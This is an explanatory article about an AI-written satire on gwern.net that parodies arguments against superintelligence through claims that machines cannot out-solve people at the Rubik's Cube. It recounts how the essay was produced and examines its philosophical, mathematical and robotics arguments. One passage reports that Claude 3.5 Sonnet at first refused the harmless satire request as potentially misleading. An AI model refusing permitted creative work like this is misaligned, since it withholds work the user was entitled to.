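# "On the Impossibility of Superintelligent Rubik's Cube Solvers": an AI-written parody of arguments against superintelligence

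## What is the essay, who wrote it, and what is it modelled on?

"On the Impossibility of Superintelligent Rubik's Cube Solvers" is a satirical essay of about 23,000 words on gwern.net, the website of the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen. It is written as an academic paper, with an abstract, footnotes and a bibliography, and argues that no machine will ever solve a Rubik's Cube better than a person can. In fact, machines already beat the best people at the cube, needing around 20 moves to their 50 or so, according to Popular Science's *One more thing artificial intelligence can beat you at*. The essay's arguments parody the ones people use to deny that there could be a superintelligence, a machine that greatly exceeds human performance in almost every intellectual task.

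Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote *On the Impossibility of Superintelligent Rubik's Cube Solvers* (2024) in June 2024. Branwen had the idea, wrote the prompt, put the sections together and published the result on Gwern.net. As part of the joke, the essay is dated 1 April 2024 and its byline lists the nine people, from Ben Garfinkel to the physicist Max Tegmark, who wrote the 2017 April Fools' paper on which it is modelled. A notice above the byline marks the text as AI-generated and fictional. The site's *'Claude AI' directory* credits the essay to "Claude-3" and a companion page about its making to "Gwern et al".

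That companion page, *On the Impossibility of Superintelligent Rubik's Cube Solvers* (Branwen, 2024), has the same title as the essay and gives the real dates. It dates the first drafts, by the older Anthropic model Claude 2, to 19 July 2023 and the final prompt to 21 June 2024. The transcript of the session with Claude 3.5 Sonnet is dated 22 June 2024.

### The 2017 paper

In *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines*, Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues (2017) set out to prove that no machine can ever be larger than a human being. They write "largeness" throughout and leave the reader to substitute "intelligence". In a footnote, they grant that lamp posts exceed people "in narrow dimensions", which mirrors the standard concession that a narrow AI, such as a chess program, can outplay any person without being generally intelligent.

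The paper has seven arguments. The first is that nobody fully understands how a fertilised egg grows into an adult, so nobody can build a machine larger than an adult. This parodies the familiar claim that engineers cannot build a superior mind until science has explained the brain. The third is that people have "universal largeness". A person can stand on a chair, climb onto someone's shoulders or put on a thick sweater, so human size has no upper limit and no machine can exceed it. This parodies the claim that human reason is universal, able to grasp anything given enough time and tools, which would leave nothing for a greater intelligence to be better at.

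The fourth argument is that fear of supersized machines is left over from our ancestors' justified fear of the biggest members of the tribe, who could hurt them or steal their mates, and is "therefore" mistaken. People have similarly dismissed worry about AI as a projection of the dominance instincts of Silicon Valley men (the paper mentions "alpha males"). The fifth argument is that machines can only ever supplement people, because a machine and a human together are always larger than the machine alone. This parodies the hope that human-machine teams will always outperform machines. It may be the loosest fit of the seven, since adding a person to a machine always adds size, while adding a weak chess player to a strong program can make the pair play worse.

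In the sixth argument, Garfinkel and colleagues concede for the sake of argument that a machine might become physically large. They then claim that "large" has a deeper, non-physical sense, as in "larger than life" and "living large", which science cannot explain and machines cannot have. This parodies the claim that a machine could do everything a thinker does and still not truly think, because it would lack consciousness. The seventh argument combines quantum measurement with Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, according to which any consistent formal system that includes enough arithmetic contains statements it can neither prove nor disprove. Garfinkel and colleagues present two lines of stochastic calculus, apologise that the remaining details are too dense for a general reader, and conclude that supersized machines are impossible. This parodies the idea, which the physicist Roger Penrose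 has done most to defend, that Gödel's theorem and quantum physics put the human mind beyond the reach of any computer.

That leaves the second argument, "The Meaninglessness of 'Human-Level Largeness'", which is the easiest to follow step by step:

1. A supersized machine is one that has passed the threshold of human-level largeness.
2. To tell whether a machine has passed it, one needs a measure of largeness. Height, volume and weight are all candidates, and so is the logarithm of girth multiplied by the square of height.
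3. The number of possible measures is infinite, and people who predict supersized machines have no particular one in mind.
4. Any future machine will therefore be larger than people on some measures and smaller on others, as machines are today.
5. So the prediction has no definite content, and there is nothing for a machine to exceed.

A container ship is longer, taller, wider and heavier than any person. Size has no single official measure, but this makes no difference because the ship is larger on every measure that anyone uses. Step 4 does not follow from step 3, because the existence of many measures does not guarantee that people will come out ahead on some of them. The same faulty inference appears in a common objection to talk of superintelligence, with "intelligence" in place of "largeness": intelligence has no single agreed measure, so "human-level" means nothing, so no machine can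 be above human level.

Philosophers call this kind of refutation a reductio ad absurdum, which means showing that an argument leads to a conclusion known to be false. It refutes the argument but leaves open whether machines will surpass people on every measure of intelligence that matters.

The paper comes closest to plain argument in its last footnote. Garfinkel and colleagues note there that many of the academics who worry about supersized machines accept that such machines are unlikely to arrive soon. These academics hold only that distant or improbable dangers deserve some preparation. The same reasoning has led them to views on pandemics and seatbelts that the paper ironically calls equally "provocative".

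Some people seriously defended arguments for impossibility that year. François Chollet, the engineer who created the deep-learning library Keras, published the essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion", which argued against the idea that machines could make themselves ever more intelligent in a runaway process. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, responded in December with *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

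### How Branwen and the models made the essay

Branwen had planned since 2017 to follow the paper with one written by an AI. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, could write short passages on why deep learning would never do some task, but their flaws became obvious well before 1,000 words. His opportunity came in July 2023, when someone on Twitter posted a challenge to write an argument that even a superintelligence would be very unlikely to solve a Rubik's Cube. The *'Claude AI' directory* lists the post under 18 July and the account name ESYudkowsky, which belongs to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk and a founder of MIRI. Claude 2 produced its draft the next day.

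Models tuned for conversation wrote essays that were vague and far too short. They tended to start without a plan, and they had limited knowledge of the 2017 paper. Branwen chose Claude 2 partly because he thought training had damaged its prose less than ChatGPT's. Claude 2 could also read a PDF, and its context window (the amount of text a model can work with at once) was large enough to hold both the 2017 paper and a new essay, so he attached the paper.

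To produce a long essay, he used a method he calls recursive expansion. The model first writes lists of ideas and names, then a title, a summary and a table of contents, and finally the sections, one by one. Each step expands on what the previous steps produced.

The main 2023 draft closely follows the 2017 paper, making the same seven arguments in the same order, with cubes in place of bodies. They begin with "The Irreducible Complexity of Rubik's Cubes" and "The Meaninglessness of 'Human-Level Cube Solving'" and end with quantum mechanics and Gödel. The abstract openly describes the paper as a satire of fallacious arguments. (Branwen's page prints this text twice, once under Claude 2 with the date and once under a later model, Claude 3 Opus, probably because of a pasting mistake.) Branwen then left the project alone for about a year, until the release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet reminded him of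 it.

In the final prompt, Branwen again supplied the 2017 paper as a PDF. He describes its targets as arguments that "either prove too much or exhibit an anthropocentric bias". An argument proves too much if the same reasoning would also prove something plainly false. He also tells the model that the paper was highly effective in advancing the discussion of AI safety. He gives no support for this claim, and it is weak evidence of the paper's influence because it was meant to motivate a language model.

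The prompt then asks for a list of fallacies sorted by discipline, from philosophy of mind to postmodernism, with at least twenty arguments and a named proponent for each. Next it asks for the title, abstract and table of contents, and then the sections, each of which the model is to draft, review and rewrite. The prompt ends with a starting list by ChatGPT-4o, an OpenAI model, of 28 arguments under sixteen headings. Some of the names are odd, so the list is not a reliable guide to who believes what. Gordon Moore, who predicted that chips would keep getting denser, is listed as a proponent of the view that hardware cannot match the brain. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, is listed beside the claim that AI lacks the data to solve cubes as people do.

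Claude 3.5 Sonnet at first refused the task on the grounds that even satire could mislead people about a serious subject. When it did write, it produced about one section at a time before reaching its output limit, so Branwen repeatedly typed "continue" and pasted the pieces into order by hand. After the main text was complete, he asked for a bibliography and then for suggestions. The model made twelve, and about half are visible in the published essay: footnotes, a section on future research, ethical guidelines for cube research, a glossary, a mock peer review and a mathematical appendix. The appendix derives a "Human Dexterity Constant" equal to pi. The peer reviewers include "Dr. Yann LeCube" and "Sir Demis Hasacube", named after the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis. For each footnote, the model quoted a paragraph and wrote a note to it, which Branwen inserted himself. He otherwise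 left the text unchanged, including its broken formatting.

### What the prompt asked for and what came out

According to its introduction, the essay contains twenty arguments, each sufficient on its own, but it has only sixteen sections of argument. The starting list probably explains the mismatch. Branwen had asked for at least twenty arguments, and that number went into the abstract, but the list had sixteen headings, and the model wrote one section for each, in the same order. The numbering below is the essay's own, with the introduction as section 1.

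| Section | Heading in the prompt | Title, shortened | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Philosophy of mind | The Chinese Room | Machines follow rules without understanding |
| 3 | Epistemology and ontology | The Hard Problem of Cube Consciousness | True solving requires felt experience |
| 4 | Computability | Gödel, Escher, Rubik | Some truths about the cube escape any formal system |
| 5 | Computational complexity | P ≠ NP | Finding the shortest solution takes too long |
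| 6 | Biological | The Biological Supremacy of Human Hands | No robot can match the hand |
| 7 | Technological | Why GPUs Can't Compete with Gray Matter | Brains outclass graphics processors |
| 8 | Robotic | The Myth of Robotic Precision | Robots vibrate, slip and adapt badly |
| 9 | Neuroscientific | Neuroplasticity | Brains keep learning; trained models are frozen |
| 10 | Statistical | When Overfitting Leads to Cube Confusion | Models memorise scrambles and fail on new ones |
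| 11 | Economic | The Insurmountable Costs | Training a super solver costs too much |
| 12 | Political | Regulatory Rubik's | The law will prevent superhuman solvers |
| 13 | More important priorities | Cubes versus Climate | The money should go to the climate |
| 14 | Religious | The Divine Right of Human Solvers | God gave the task to people |
| 15 | Humanist | Preserving the Cultural Heritage | Machines have no part in cubing culture |
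| 16 | Environmentalist | The Carbon Footprint | Cube-solving AI emits too much carbon |
| 17 | Postmodernist | Deconstructing "Solved" | "Solved" is a social convention that machines cannot share |

Only two of the seven arguments from 2017 have a clear successor here, the hard problem in section 3 and Gödel in section 4. The essay mostly borrows the 2017 paper's frame: the byline, the April date, the title pattern, an abstract that follows the old one almost phrase for phrase, and the boast that every argument would be enough by itself.

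The ending departs furthest from the instructions. Branwen had asked for a conclusion that dismisses "fringe alarmists", denies any danger, and calls for cube research to go as fast as possible, because cubes are fun and the authors need venture capital. That would have mocked people who dismiss the risks of AI while raising money to build it. The published essay instead ends by praising human solvers as "the universe's premier cube solvers", who should pick up their cubes with pride, so it mocks human vanity rather than the fundraisers. This may be partly because sections 11, 13 and 16 all object to spending money and energy on such research, and a call for more of both would have contradicted them. A revised draft by Claude 2 had followed the instructions more closely, ending with a duty to accelerate research on better, but always subhuman, solvers "with proper funding and vision".

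### Branwen's verdict and the reception

Branwen judges the essay "mostly successful". He finds it highly coherent for its length, fairly effective as satire of many arguments about AI, and not too damaged by chatbot prose. He thinks he could have written a better one himself, but it would have taken far longer and probably covered many fewer topics.

The praise for the essay's breadth seems fair, but a reader may be less generous about its coherence and style. The essay credits a record solve of 3.47 seconds to Yusheng Du in its introduction and to Feliks Zemdegs in sections 3 and 6. Sections 11 and 16 both compare the carbon emissions from training one AI model to the lifetime emissions of five cars. In eleven of the sixteen sections, the closing paragraphs call something a "testament", such as the cube, the hand or a successful solve.

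Some of Branwen's proposed improvements would address this. He suggests revising each section separately, because he could not tell how often the model had actually reviewed its drafts as instructed. He also suggests further passes to add fake citations, footnotes and running gags, and wanted cleaner formatting and extra sections, such as a rebuttal. His most ambitious proposal is to automate the whole process through Anthropic's API, generate 10 to 20 versions of the essay, and have a language model pick the best.

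The *June 2024 Gwern.net newsletter with links on TODO* (2024) lists the essay first among that month's writings. The essay has received almost no published discussion outside gwern.net.

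## Is the essay fair to the arguments from consciousness and mathematics?

Sections 2 to 5 parody arguments by well-known authors, so readers can compare the parodies with the originals. The section on P versus NP is the fairest. The section on the hard problem treats someone on the essay's side as an opponent, and the parody argument in the Gödel section fails for a reason that does not apply to the original. The Chinese Room section is unfair to John Searle's 1980 paper, but it fits his 2014 book review.

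### The Chinese Room

Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*, imagined himself locked in a room with Chinese writing he cannot read. Rules in English tell him which symbols to hand back when he is given others. He gets so good at following them that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's, yet he does not understand a word. A computer running the same rules has nothing he lacks, so running a program cannot be enough for understanding.

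Searle argues only against "strong AI", the claim that a suitably programmed computer literally understands. He has no objection to "weak AI", the use of computers as tools for studying the mind. He accepts that machines can think, since brains are machines, and that an artificial machine might think if it had the causal powers of a brain. He also assumes that the room's answers are perfect, because the thought experiment would prove nothing if they were bad.

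In the essay's version, a person who cannot solve the cube has a book that lists every position and the moves to make. By following the book, the person ends up with a solved cube. According to the essay, this person has no idea what they are doing, and a computer that works the same way can never "truly solve" a cube either. The argument depends on the word "truly". The abstract promises a proof that machines will never solve cubes faster than people, but the section argues only that they will do it without insight or joy.

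The book would be enormous, because the cube has 43,252,003,274,489,856,000 positions, a figure that appears in one of the early drafts on Branwen's companion page. Each of the six faces can make three different turns, so there are 18 possible moves, and recording one takes 5 bits. A table listing only the next move for each position would need about 2.2 × 10²⁰ bits, or 27 exabytes, enough to fill 27 million one-terabyte drives. Real solving programs use tables that fit in an ordinary computer's memory, because they search for a solution instead of looking it up. A thought experiment can use a book of any size, so this doesn't damage the logic, but the book is a poor picture of how machines solve cubes.

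One of Searle's replies to his critics raises a more serious problem. Some of them argued that the man does not understand Chinese but the whole system of man, rules and paper does. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head, and he still would not understand Chinese. This reply does not work for the cube, because solving a cube, unlike understanding Chinese, requires nothing beyond producing the right moves. A person who has memorised rules for solving any scramble, and can apply them, can solve the cube, and most people learn this way.

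So the section misses the 1980 paper. But in October 2014, Searle reviewed *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's book on the dangers of advanced AI, for the New York Review of Books. Hibbard (2014), in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"*, quotes the central passage, where Searle wrote that superintelligent computers would have "no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency", and that this is why there is no real danger of their rising up and killing us. He granted that behaviour alone is enough for flying planes or winning at chess, and he would presumably have granted the same for solving cubes. But he thought a machine could not have real malice without consciousness.

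That may be true of malice, but a machine can be dangerous without malice. Häggström shows this in *Does the 'Chinese room' argument preclude a robot uprising?*, while granting Searle the whole Chinese Room argument. He calls whatever plays the part of a desire in an unconscious machine a "z-desire" (z for zombie). A chess program that tunes itself by playing against itself may develop a z-desire to put both rooks on the c-file in certain positions, although no programmer told it to. The program acts on this z-desire without being conscious, and a machine with a z-desire to wipe out humanity would be no safer than one with a real desire to do so.

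Hibbard likewise argues that the danger lies in what machines do, whether or not they are conscious. MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015) credits Searle's review with exposing ambiguities in our concepts of mind, but says it barely touches Bostrom's ideas. Searle inferred from "it has no real desires" that "it will not set out to destroy us". The essay makes the same mistake when it infers from "it does not truly solve" that "it will not outperform us".

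### The hard problem of consciousness

In 1995, the philosopher David Chalmers divided the problems of consciousness into two kinds. The "easy" problems are to explain how the brain does things such as telling colours apart, reporting its own states and controlling behaviour. They are easy only in the sense that finding the right mechanism would solve them. The hard problem is to explain why any of this comes with experience, such as what it is like to see red.

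In section 3, the essay treats experience as part of solving. It argues that the solver must see the orange against the blue, feel the faces click and enjoy the triumph, and that nobody knows how to give a machine such experiences. The essay also discusses the philosophical zombie, an imaginary being that is physically identical to a person but has no experience, and grants that it would handle the cube "with the same speed and efficiency". But if a zombie is as fast as a person, experience adds nothing to speed, and a lack of experience cannot stop a machine from being faster. The essay anticipates this objection and replies that "The argument is not about efficiency or speed", although its abstract is about speed.

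The starting list in Branwen's prompt gives Chalmers as the proponent of the claim that understanding a cube requires consciousness, "which AI cannot achieve". He is a strange choice. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, defends an argument that superintelligence is coming:

1. There will be AI at least as intelligent as people, probably within centuries.
2. Within decades of that, there will be AI more intelligent than any person.
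3. Within further decades, there will be AI as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse.

Each step assumes that no disaster or deliberate decision prevents it. Chalmers put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at more than half. For this argument, he measures intelligence entirely by behaviour, because a machine with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not it was conscious. He also believes that a machine that copied the brain's computational structure, as well as its outputs, would be conscious, so he rejects the claim that AI cannot achieve consciousness. His case for superintelligence does not depend on AI being conscious.

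His views had not changed much nine years later. *Is Superintelligence Impossible?* (Brockman, 2019) is a conversation between Chalmers, who placed himself "on the side of possible", and Daniel Dennett. The two had been arguing about consciousness for twenty years, but Dennett agreed with almost everything Chalmers said. Dennett thought conscious AI was possible in principle but did not expect to see it. He said that the world already has plenty of conscious agents and that artificial ones would not be as good.

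The essay misrepresents Dennett too. In section 2, it credits him with identifying the "intentional stance" fallacy, the error of attributing understanding to systems that only behave as if they had it. Dennett coined the term for a strategy he recommended. He argued that the best way to predict a chess computer's moves is to treat it as wanting to win and knowing the rules, and that if this works reliably, there is no further question about whether the computer "really" has beliefs and desires. Nothing in the text suggests that the misreading is a joke about scholars who misread their sources, though it could be. Dennett did not favor treating every machine as a mind, and he complained that the human manner of assistants such as Siri hides how little they understand.

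A stronger argument from consciousness would claim that some abilities require it. That may be true, but we would need evidence for each ability, and existing solvers already show that solving the cube doesn't require consciousness. Of the writers discussed here, Searle in 2014 comes closest to the view the section mocks, though he was writing about motives rather than skill.

### Gödel's theorem

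To prove his first incompleteness theorem, Kurt Gödel showed how to construct, for any suitable formal system F, a sentence G that amounts to "F cannot prove G". If F is consistent, it cannot prove G, and so G is true. The philosopher J. R. Lucas in 1961, and Roger Penrose later, built an argument about minds on this:

1. Suppose a machine could prove exactly what a human mathematician can. Its rules would amount to a formal system F.
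2. If F is consistent, the machine cannot prove the sentence G for that system.
3. The mathematician can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that G is true.
4. So the mathematician can do something that the machine cannot, which contradicts step 1.

Critics usually attack step 3. The mathematician can be sure of G only by being sure that F is consistent, and nobody could inspect a system as complicated as a human mind and see that it contains no contradiction.

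The essay uses Gödel's theorem to argue that a solving program works within a formal system, so there must be truths about cube solving that the program cannot prove. It suggests "This cube state is optimally solvable in n moves" as an example. But the theorem guarantees only that some sentence is unprovable, and it will not be this one. A program can find out whether n moves are enough by trying every sequence of up to n moves. There are finitely many, and the completed search is a proof either way.

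The essay also gives the example of a claim that one solving algorithm always needs fewer moves than another. A program can settle this by running both on every position and counting the moves. Someone could still make Gödel's incompleteness theorems relevant by writing an algorithm that makes no moves until it finds a contradiction in a formal system of mathematics. That system might then be unable to prove that the algorithm never starts, but the difficulty would have nothing to do with the cube.

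God's number, the most moves any scramble needs when solved optimally, is an especially bad example for the essay. Section 4 uses it to illustrate what an AI may never be able to prove for larger cubes, but Section 5 reports that a computer search using about 35 years of processor time helped to prove its value for the standard cube.

Tomas Rokicki, Herbert Kociemba, Morley Davidson and John Dethridge completed that proof in 2010. Mathematicians already knew of a position that needs 20 moves, so the team had to show that none needs more. They divided the positions into about 2.2 billion sets of 19.5 billion each. Many sets were mirror images or rotations of others, or overlapped with them, which left about 56 million to check. A program found a solution of 20 moves or fewer for every position in those sets, at about 20 seconds per set. It didn't have to find the optimal solutions, which saved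 a great deal of work.

God's number for the 4×4×4 cube remains unknown because the cube has about 7.4 × 10⁴⁵ positions, too many for a search of this kind. The number of positions is still finite, so Gödel's theorem is no obstacle there either.

None of this refutes Penrose. His Gödel argument is about statements that cover infinitely many numbers, and about the insight that lets mathematicians recognise some of those statements as true. Solving the cube is not a test of this argument, because a machine can in principle check every case of a finite puzzle.

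Superintelligence may be possible even on Penrose's view. Chalmers points out that Penrose considers the brain a physical mechanism that relies on quantum processes no algorithm can reproduce. If Penrose is right, engineers might build machines that use the same processes. The parody works better against people who cite Gödel as a general limit on machines without naming anything a machine needs to prove but can't.

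### P versus NP

A computer can solve a problem in polynomial time if the time needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. P is the class of problems that computers can solve in polynomial time, and NP is the class whose answers they can check in polynomial time. Stephen Cook asked in 1971 whether the two classes are the same. The essay relies on the common expectation that they are not, but its argument fails either way.

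The essay is right that there is an NP-complete problem here. *Solving the Rubik's Cube Optimally is NP-complete* (Demaine, Eisenstat and Rudoy, 2017) considers cubes of every size, n×n×n, and proves that it is NP-complete to decide whether a scrambled cube can be solved in at most k moves. The proof turns a known NP-complete problem into a cube problem. The known problem is to decide whether a grid of points has a Hamiltonian cycle, a closed route that visits every point exactly once. A fast method for the cube problem would therefore also give a fast method for the grid problem. The paper proves the result first for a flat n×n×1 puzzle and then for the cube, which settled a question that others had raised as early as 1984. *Algorithms for Solving Rubik's Cubes* (2011) had already proved it for the flat puzzle when some pieces are ignored.

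The essay misuses this result in two ways. NP-completeness concerns how a problem gets harder as n grows, so it implies nothing about the 3×3×3 cube, whose size is fixed. The essay also holds machines to a higher standard than people, requiring a machine to find the shortest solution faster than people find any solution, even though it admits that people don't look for the shortest one. Finding some solution is easy at every size. Computational Complexity's *The Complexity of Rubik's Cube* (2017) explains that group theory gives polynomial-time methods for solving an n×n×n cube, and a machine can use them as well as a person can.

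That blog post was a response to New Scientist, which had shown the same confusion in earnest. Its headline about the 2017 proof said it was not readers' fault, because solving a cube quickly was "officially hard", and the blogger replied, "No, it's still you."

The essay next describes a hypothetical machine that solves any 3×3×3 cube optimally in one second, and estimates that it would take 12 days for a 4×4×4, 34,865 years for a 5×5×5 and 36 billion years for a 6×6×6. These are roughly correct conversions of 2²⁰, 2⁴⁰ and 2⁶⁰ seconds, but the exponents are invented. A proof of NP-completeness does not provide running times. Counting positions does not produce these exponents either, since the 4×4×4 cube has about 2⁸⁷ times as many positions as the 3×3×3.

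The prompt lists Cook as the argument's proponent, though he only posed the question. *Complexity no Bar to AI*, another essay on gwern.net, quotes two people who did use complexity against predictions about AI. One is the writer Ramez Naam, who argued that AIs will not rapidly design ever better successors. He wrote that if the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a new one only 70% as intelligent as itself.

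The 70% appears to be the square root of the AI's intelligence, 2, divided by 2. But by that formula a team with intelligence 1 could build only a machine with intelligence 1, and Naam's team has built one with intelligence 2. If the formula is scaled to fit the team's achievement, the AI's successor has an intelligence of about 2.8, a 41% improvement. Later gains shrink, and the series levels off at 4. Naam is therefore right that this assumption rules out a runaway if resources stay fixed, but the machines still end up about four times as intelligent as the team that built the first one.

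The other is Nathan Myhrvold, a former chief technology officer of Microsoft, who wrote that some mathematical problems will always be hard or impossible for computers, so people who can work on hard problems "need never fear for lack of work". His argument is very close to the essay's parody, because the problems are hard for people too. *Complexity no Bar to AI* points out that chess and Go are hard in the same sense, and machines play both at superhuman levels.

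The same piece quotes the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson, who notes that P ≠ NP would plausibly limit brains as much as computers, and that robots would only need better rules of thumb than ours to defeat humanity. Rules of thumb can be very good even for NP-hard problems, such as finding the shortest route through a set of cities (the travelling salesman problem). By 2007, a program had found a route through 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.0474% of the shortest possible.

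In "Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science" (2024), the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and colleagues made a more careful argument from complexity. They set out to prove that no practical method can learn human-like behaviour from examples, and their proof covers even a machine that does only somewhat better than chance. The computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy replied that the proof depends on an unjustified assumption about how the examples are distributed. Human behaviour has its own structure, and a particular learning system may be well suited to it. If he is right, the proof has a subtler version of the essay's problem with n×n×n cubes, because a whole family of problems can be hard even when the particular problem that matters is not.

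## Do real machines refute the arguments from human hands, brains and learning?

Real machines mostly refute these arguments. Most of the claims in sections 6 to 10 exaggerate a real difficulty in robotics or machine learning, but all five sections were already out of date as arguments that no machine will outdo people at the cube before Claude wrote them. The argument about hands holds up best, if it is limited to robots with fingers.

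### The records

The fastest robot solve took 0.081 seconds. Guinness World Records' *Fastest robot to solve a puzzle cube* credits it to Mitsubishi Electric's Nagoya Works, whose robot solved a very hard scramble at the first attempt on 26 November 2026. Parolari (2026), in *El robot que resuelve el cubo de Rubik en 0,081 segundos*, gives the robot's name as TOKUFASTbot Ver.2.

The human record is 2.51 seconds, about 31 times as long. Xuanyi Geng, a boy from China, set it at the Guangzhou Grand Open 2026, the Russian news agency РИА Новости reported on 15 October in *Мальчик из Китая установил новый мировой рекорд по сбору кубика Рубика* (2026). He took the record from Teodor Zajder of Poland, who at nine became the first person to finish in under three seconds, according to Guinness World Records' *Fastest time to solve a 3x3x3 rotating puzzle cube*.

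| Date | Record holder | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Robot | 64 |
| November 2016 | Robot: Sub1 Reloaded | 0.637 |
| 2018 | Robot: MIT | 0.38 |
| November 2018 | Person: Yusheng Du | 3.47 |
| June 2023 | Person: Max Park | 3.13 |
| May 2024 | Robot: Mitsubishi Electric | 0.305 |
| April 2025 | Person: Xuanyi Geng | 3.05 |
| April 2025 | Robot: Purdue University students | 0.103 |
| February 2026 | Person: Teodor Zajder | 2.76 |
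| 2026 (reported in October) | Person: Xuanyi Geng | 2.51 |
| November 2026 | Robot: Mitsubishi Electric | 0.081 |

In 2009 robots were far slower than the best person, who needed 7.08 seconds, so the evidence then supported doubts about robot hands. The robot figure for that year comes from Senda, in *Japanese company's robot solves a puzzle cube in 0.305 seconds*. Robots overtook people in 2011, when CubeStormer II, a Lego machine controlled by a phone, solved the cube in 5.27 seconds against a human record of 5.66. Five years later, the German engineer Albert Beer's Sub1 Reloaded took 0.637 seconds, as The Christian Science Monitor reported in *Robot sets new Rubik’s Cube record*.

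The essay sometimes credits Du's solve to Feliks Zemdegs, and it is out of date about the human record. It calls 3.47 seconds the current record, but Park had beaten that time a year before Claude wrote the text, according to The Outlier's *Max Park’s 3.13-second world record underscores his dominance in speedcubing* (2024). Park's time still headed the World Cube Association's *Records* in about June 2024. Section 9 praises Park as the holder of several world records but does not mention that the record for the fastest solve was one of them.

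### How a cube robot works

The first TOKUFASTbot came from a team that builds machines for winding the coils of electric motors. Nakaue (2024), in *Core Technologies of Cube Solving Robot and Coil Winding Machine*, breaks its work into three steps:

1. Cameras photograph the cube, and software identifies the colour of each square.
2. A program works out which faces to turn, and in what order.
3. Motors make the turns.

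For the second step, robots commonly use a two-phase method that Herbert Kociemba, one of the four people behind the proof of God's number, devised in the early 1990s. The first phase looks for a short sequence of moves that brings the cube into a restricted set of positions, from which it can be solved using any turns of the top and bottom faces but only half turns of the other four. The program has to distinguish about 2.2 billion cases in this phase, which correspond to the sets in the God's number proof and are few enough for precomputed tables to guide the search. The second phase solves the cube with the restricted moves. The program then tries longer first phases, in case one of them shortens the whole solution, and stops when the total is short enough. An ordinary computer can find a solution of about 20 moves this way in a few milliseconds. The solution may not be the shortest possible,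 but a robot trying for a speed record usually does better to start turning than to keep searching for a shorter one.

In the fastest machines, six motors each hold the centre of one face. The centres stay in the same positions relative to one another, so the robot never has to let go of the cube or shift its grip, as fingers do. The first TOKUFASTbot made a quarter turn in 0.009 seconds, according to Mitsubishi Electric's press release *「パズルキューブを最速で解くロボット」ギネス世界記録TM認定* (2024). At that speed, twenty quarter turns take 0.18 of the robot's 0.305 seconds, leaving about an eighth of a second for everything else, including the extra time for half turns. If the new robot also needs about 20 moves, it has roughly four milliseconds for each.

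Section 6 of the essay reports that an MIT robot solved the cube in 0.38 seconds, then dismisses the result by claiming that the cube had inertial sensors and custom colours and that the robot just replayed a solution computed in advance. But Ben Katz, who built the robot with Jared Di Carlo, wrote in 2018 that the 0.38 seconds included taking the pictures and computing the solution as well as moving the cube. The robot read the cube through webcams, so it did not need sensors inside it. Custom colours would make the cube easier to read, but they would not help a robot find a solution or turn the faces.

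The complaint about modified cubes is stronger. A motor shaft has to attach to the centre of each face, and the Purdue students gave their cube a stronger 3D-printed core so that it would survive. But the complaint doesn't apply to CubeStormer 3, which gripped the cube from outside with Lego arms. It solved the cube in 3.253 seconds in 2014, faster than the 3.47 seconds that the essay treats as the human record.

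Section 8 repeats the excuse about computing in advance, this time for Sub1 Reloaded. It adds that robots get time to analyse the cube before they start, while people can pick one up and "immediately begin solving". This is backwards. Competition rules give a person up to 15 seconds to study the cube before the clock starts, and section 3 of the essay mentions this inspection period. In Beer's description of the original Sub1, shutters cover the webcams until someone presses the start button.

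The rest of section 8 lists real engineering problems, such as play in the gears, vibration, and parts that expand as they warm up. The essay treats each as a permanent disadvantage, but engineers only have to keep the errors small enough for the next face to turn. Factories already pay for that kind of accuracy. Nakaue says fast, precise positioning is a core technology of both the cube robot and the coil-winding machines.

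### Brains, chips and learning

Section 7 of the essay compares the brain's 20 watts with the 400 watts of an Nvidia A100, a chip used for training AI. The figures are about right, but watts measure energy per second, and the robot finishes sooner. At 20 watts, a brain uses about 50 joules in 2.51 seconds. At 400 watts, the chip would use about 32 joules in 0.081 seconds. The comparison is rough because it leaves out the robot's motors and the person's muscles and inspection time. It also favors the essay's argument, because Kociemba's method does not need a graphics chip.

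The section then concedes that a supercomputer might calculate an optimal solution faster than Du could solve the cube, but claims that the computer could not carry out that solution on a physical cube at anything like human speed. The MIT robot described one section earlier had already solved a physical cube faster than humans do.

Section 9 contrasts the brain, which rewires itself with practice, with models that stop learning once training ends. Many models do stop, but a program that can already solve every position doesn't need to keep learning, and Kociemba's program never learns at all. Practice helped Geng improve from 3.05 seconds to 2.51, and Mitsubishi's engineers improved from 0.305 seconds to 0.081 by building a better robot.

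A more serious version of this argument is about jobs. In June 2025, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote that language models do not improve over months of work as an employee does, because they cannot take in feedback and build up knowledge of a particular workplace. He took this as a reason to expect AI to transform the economy later than some forecasters thought, but did not claim that the problem could not be solved. The cube is a poor test of his argument because its rules never change, so a solver has nothing new to learn on the job.

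### Overfitting and DeepCubeA

A model overfits when it learns its training examples too closely and does badly on new ones. Section 10 of the essay describes a hypothetical AI that has trained on a million solves and fails on any scramble it has not seen. Since no training set can cover more than a tiny fraction of the cube's 43 quintillion positions, the essay concludes that the problem is permanent.

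DeepCubeA had disproved this in 2019. Forest Agostinelli, Stephen McAleer and colleagues at the University of California, Irvine, trained it without any human solves, by working back from the solved cube:

1. Start with a solved cube and scramble it with up to 30 random quarter turns. This gives practice positions at many distances from the goal.
2. Have a neural network estimate how many turns each position is from solved.
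3. Look at the 12 positions one quarter turn away, take the lowest estimate among them, and add one. The result is a new target for the original position. The solved cube always counts as zero.
4. Adjust the network towards these targets and repeat.

If J(s) is the estimate for position s, the target is the minimum of 1 + J(s′) over the 12 neighbours s′. At first the estimates are useless except for positions one turn from solved, where the correct value is 1. Those estimates then provide accurate targets for positions two turns away, and accurate estimates gradually spread outwards. To solve a scramble, DeepCubeA searches through possible moves, using the network to decide which positions to explore first.

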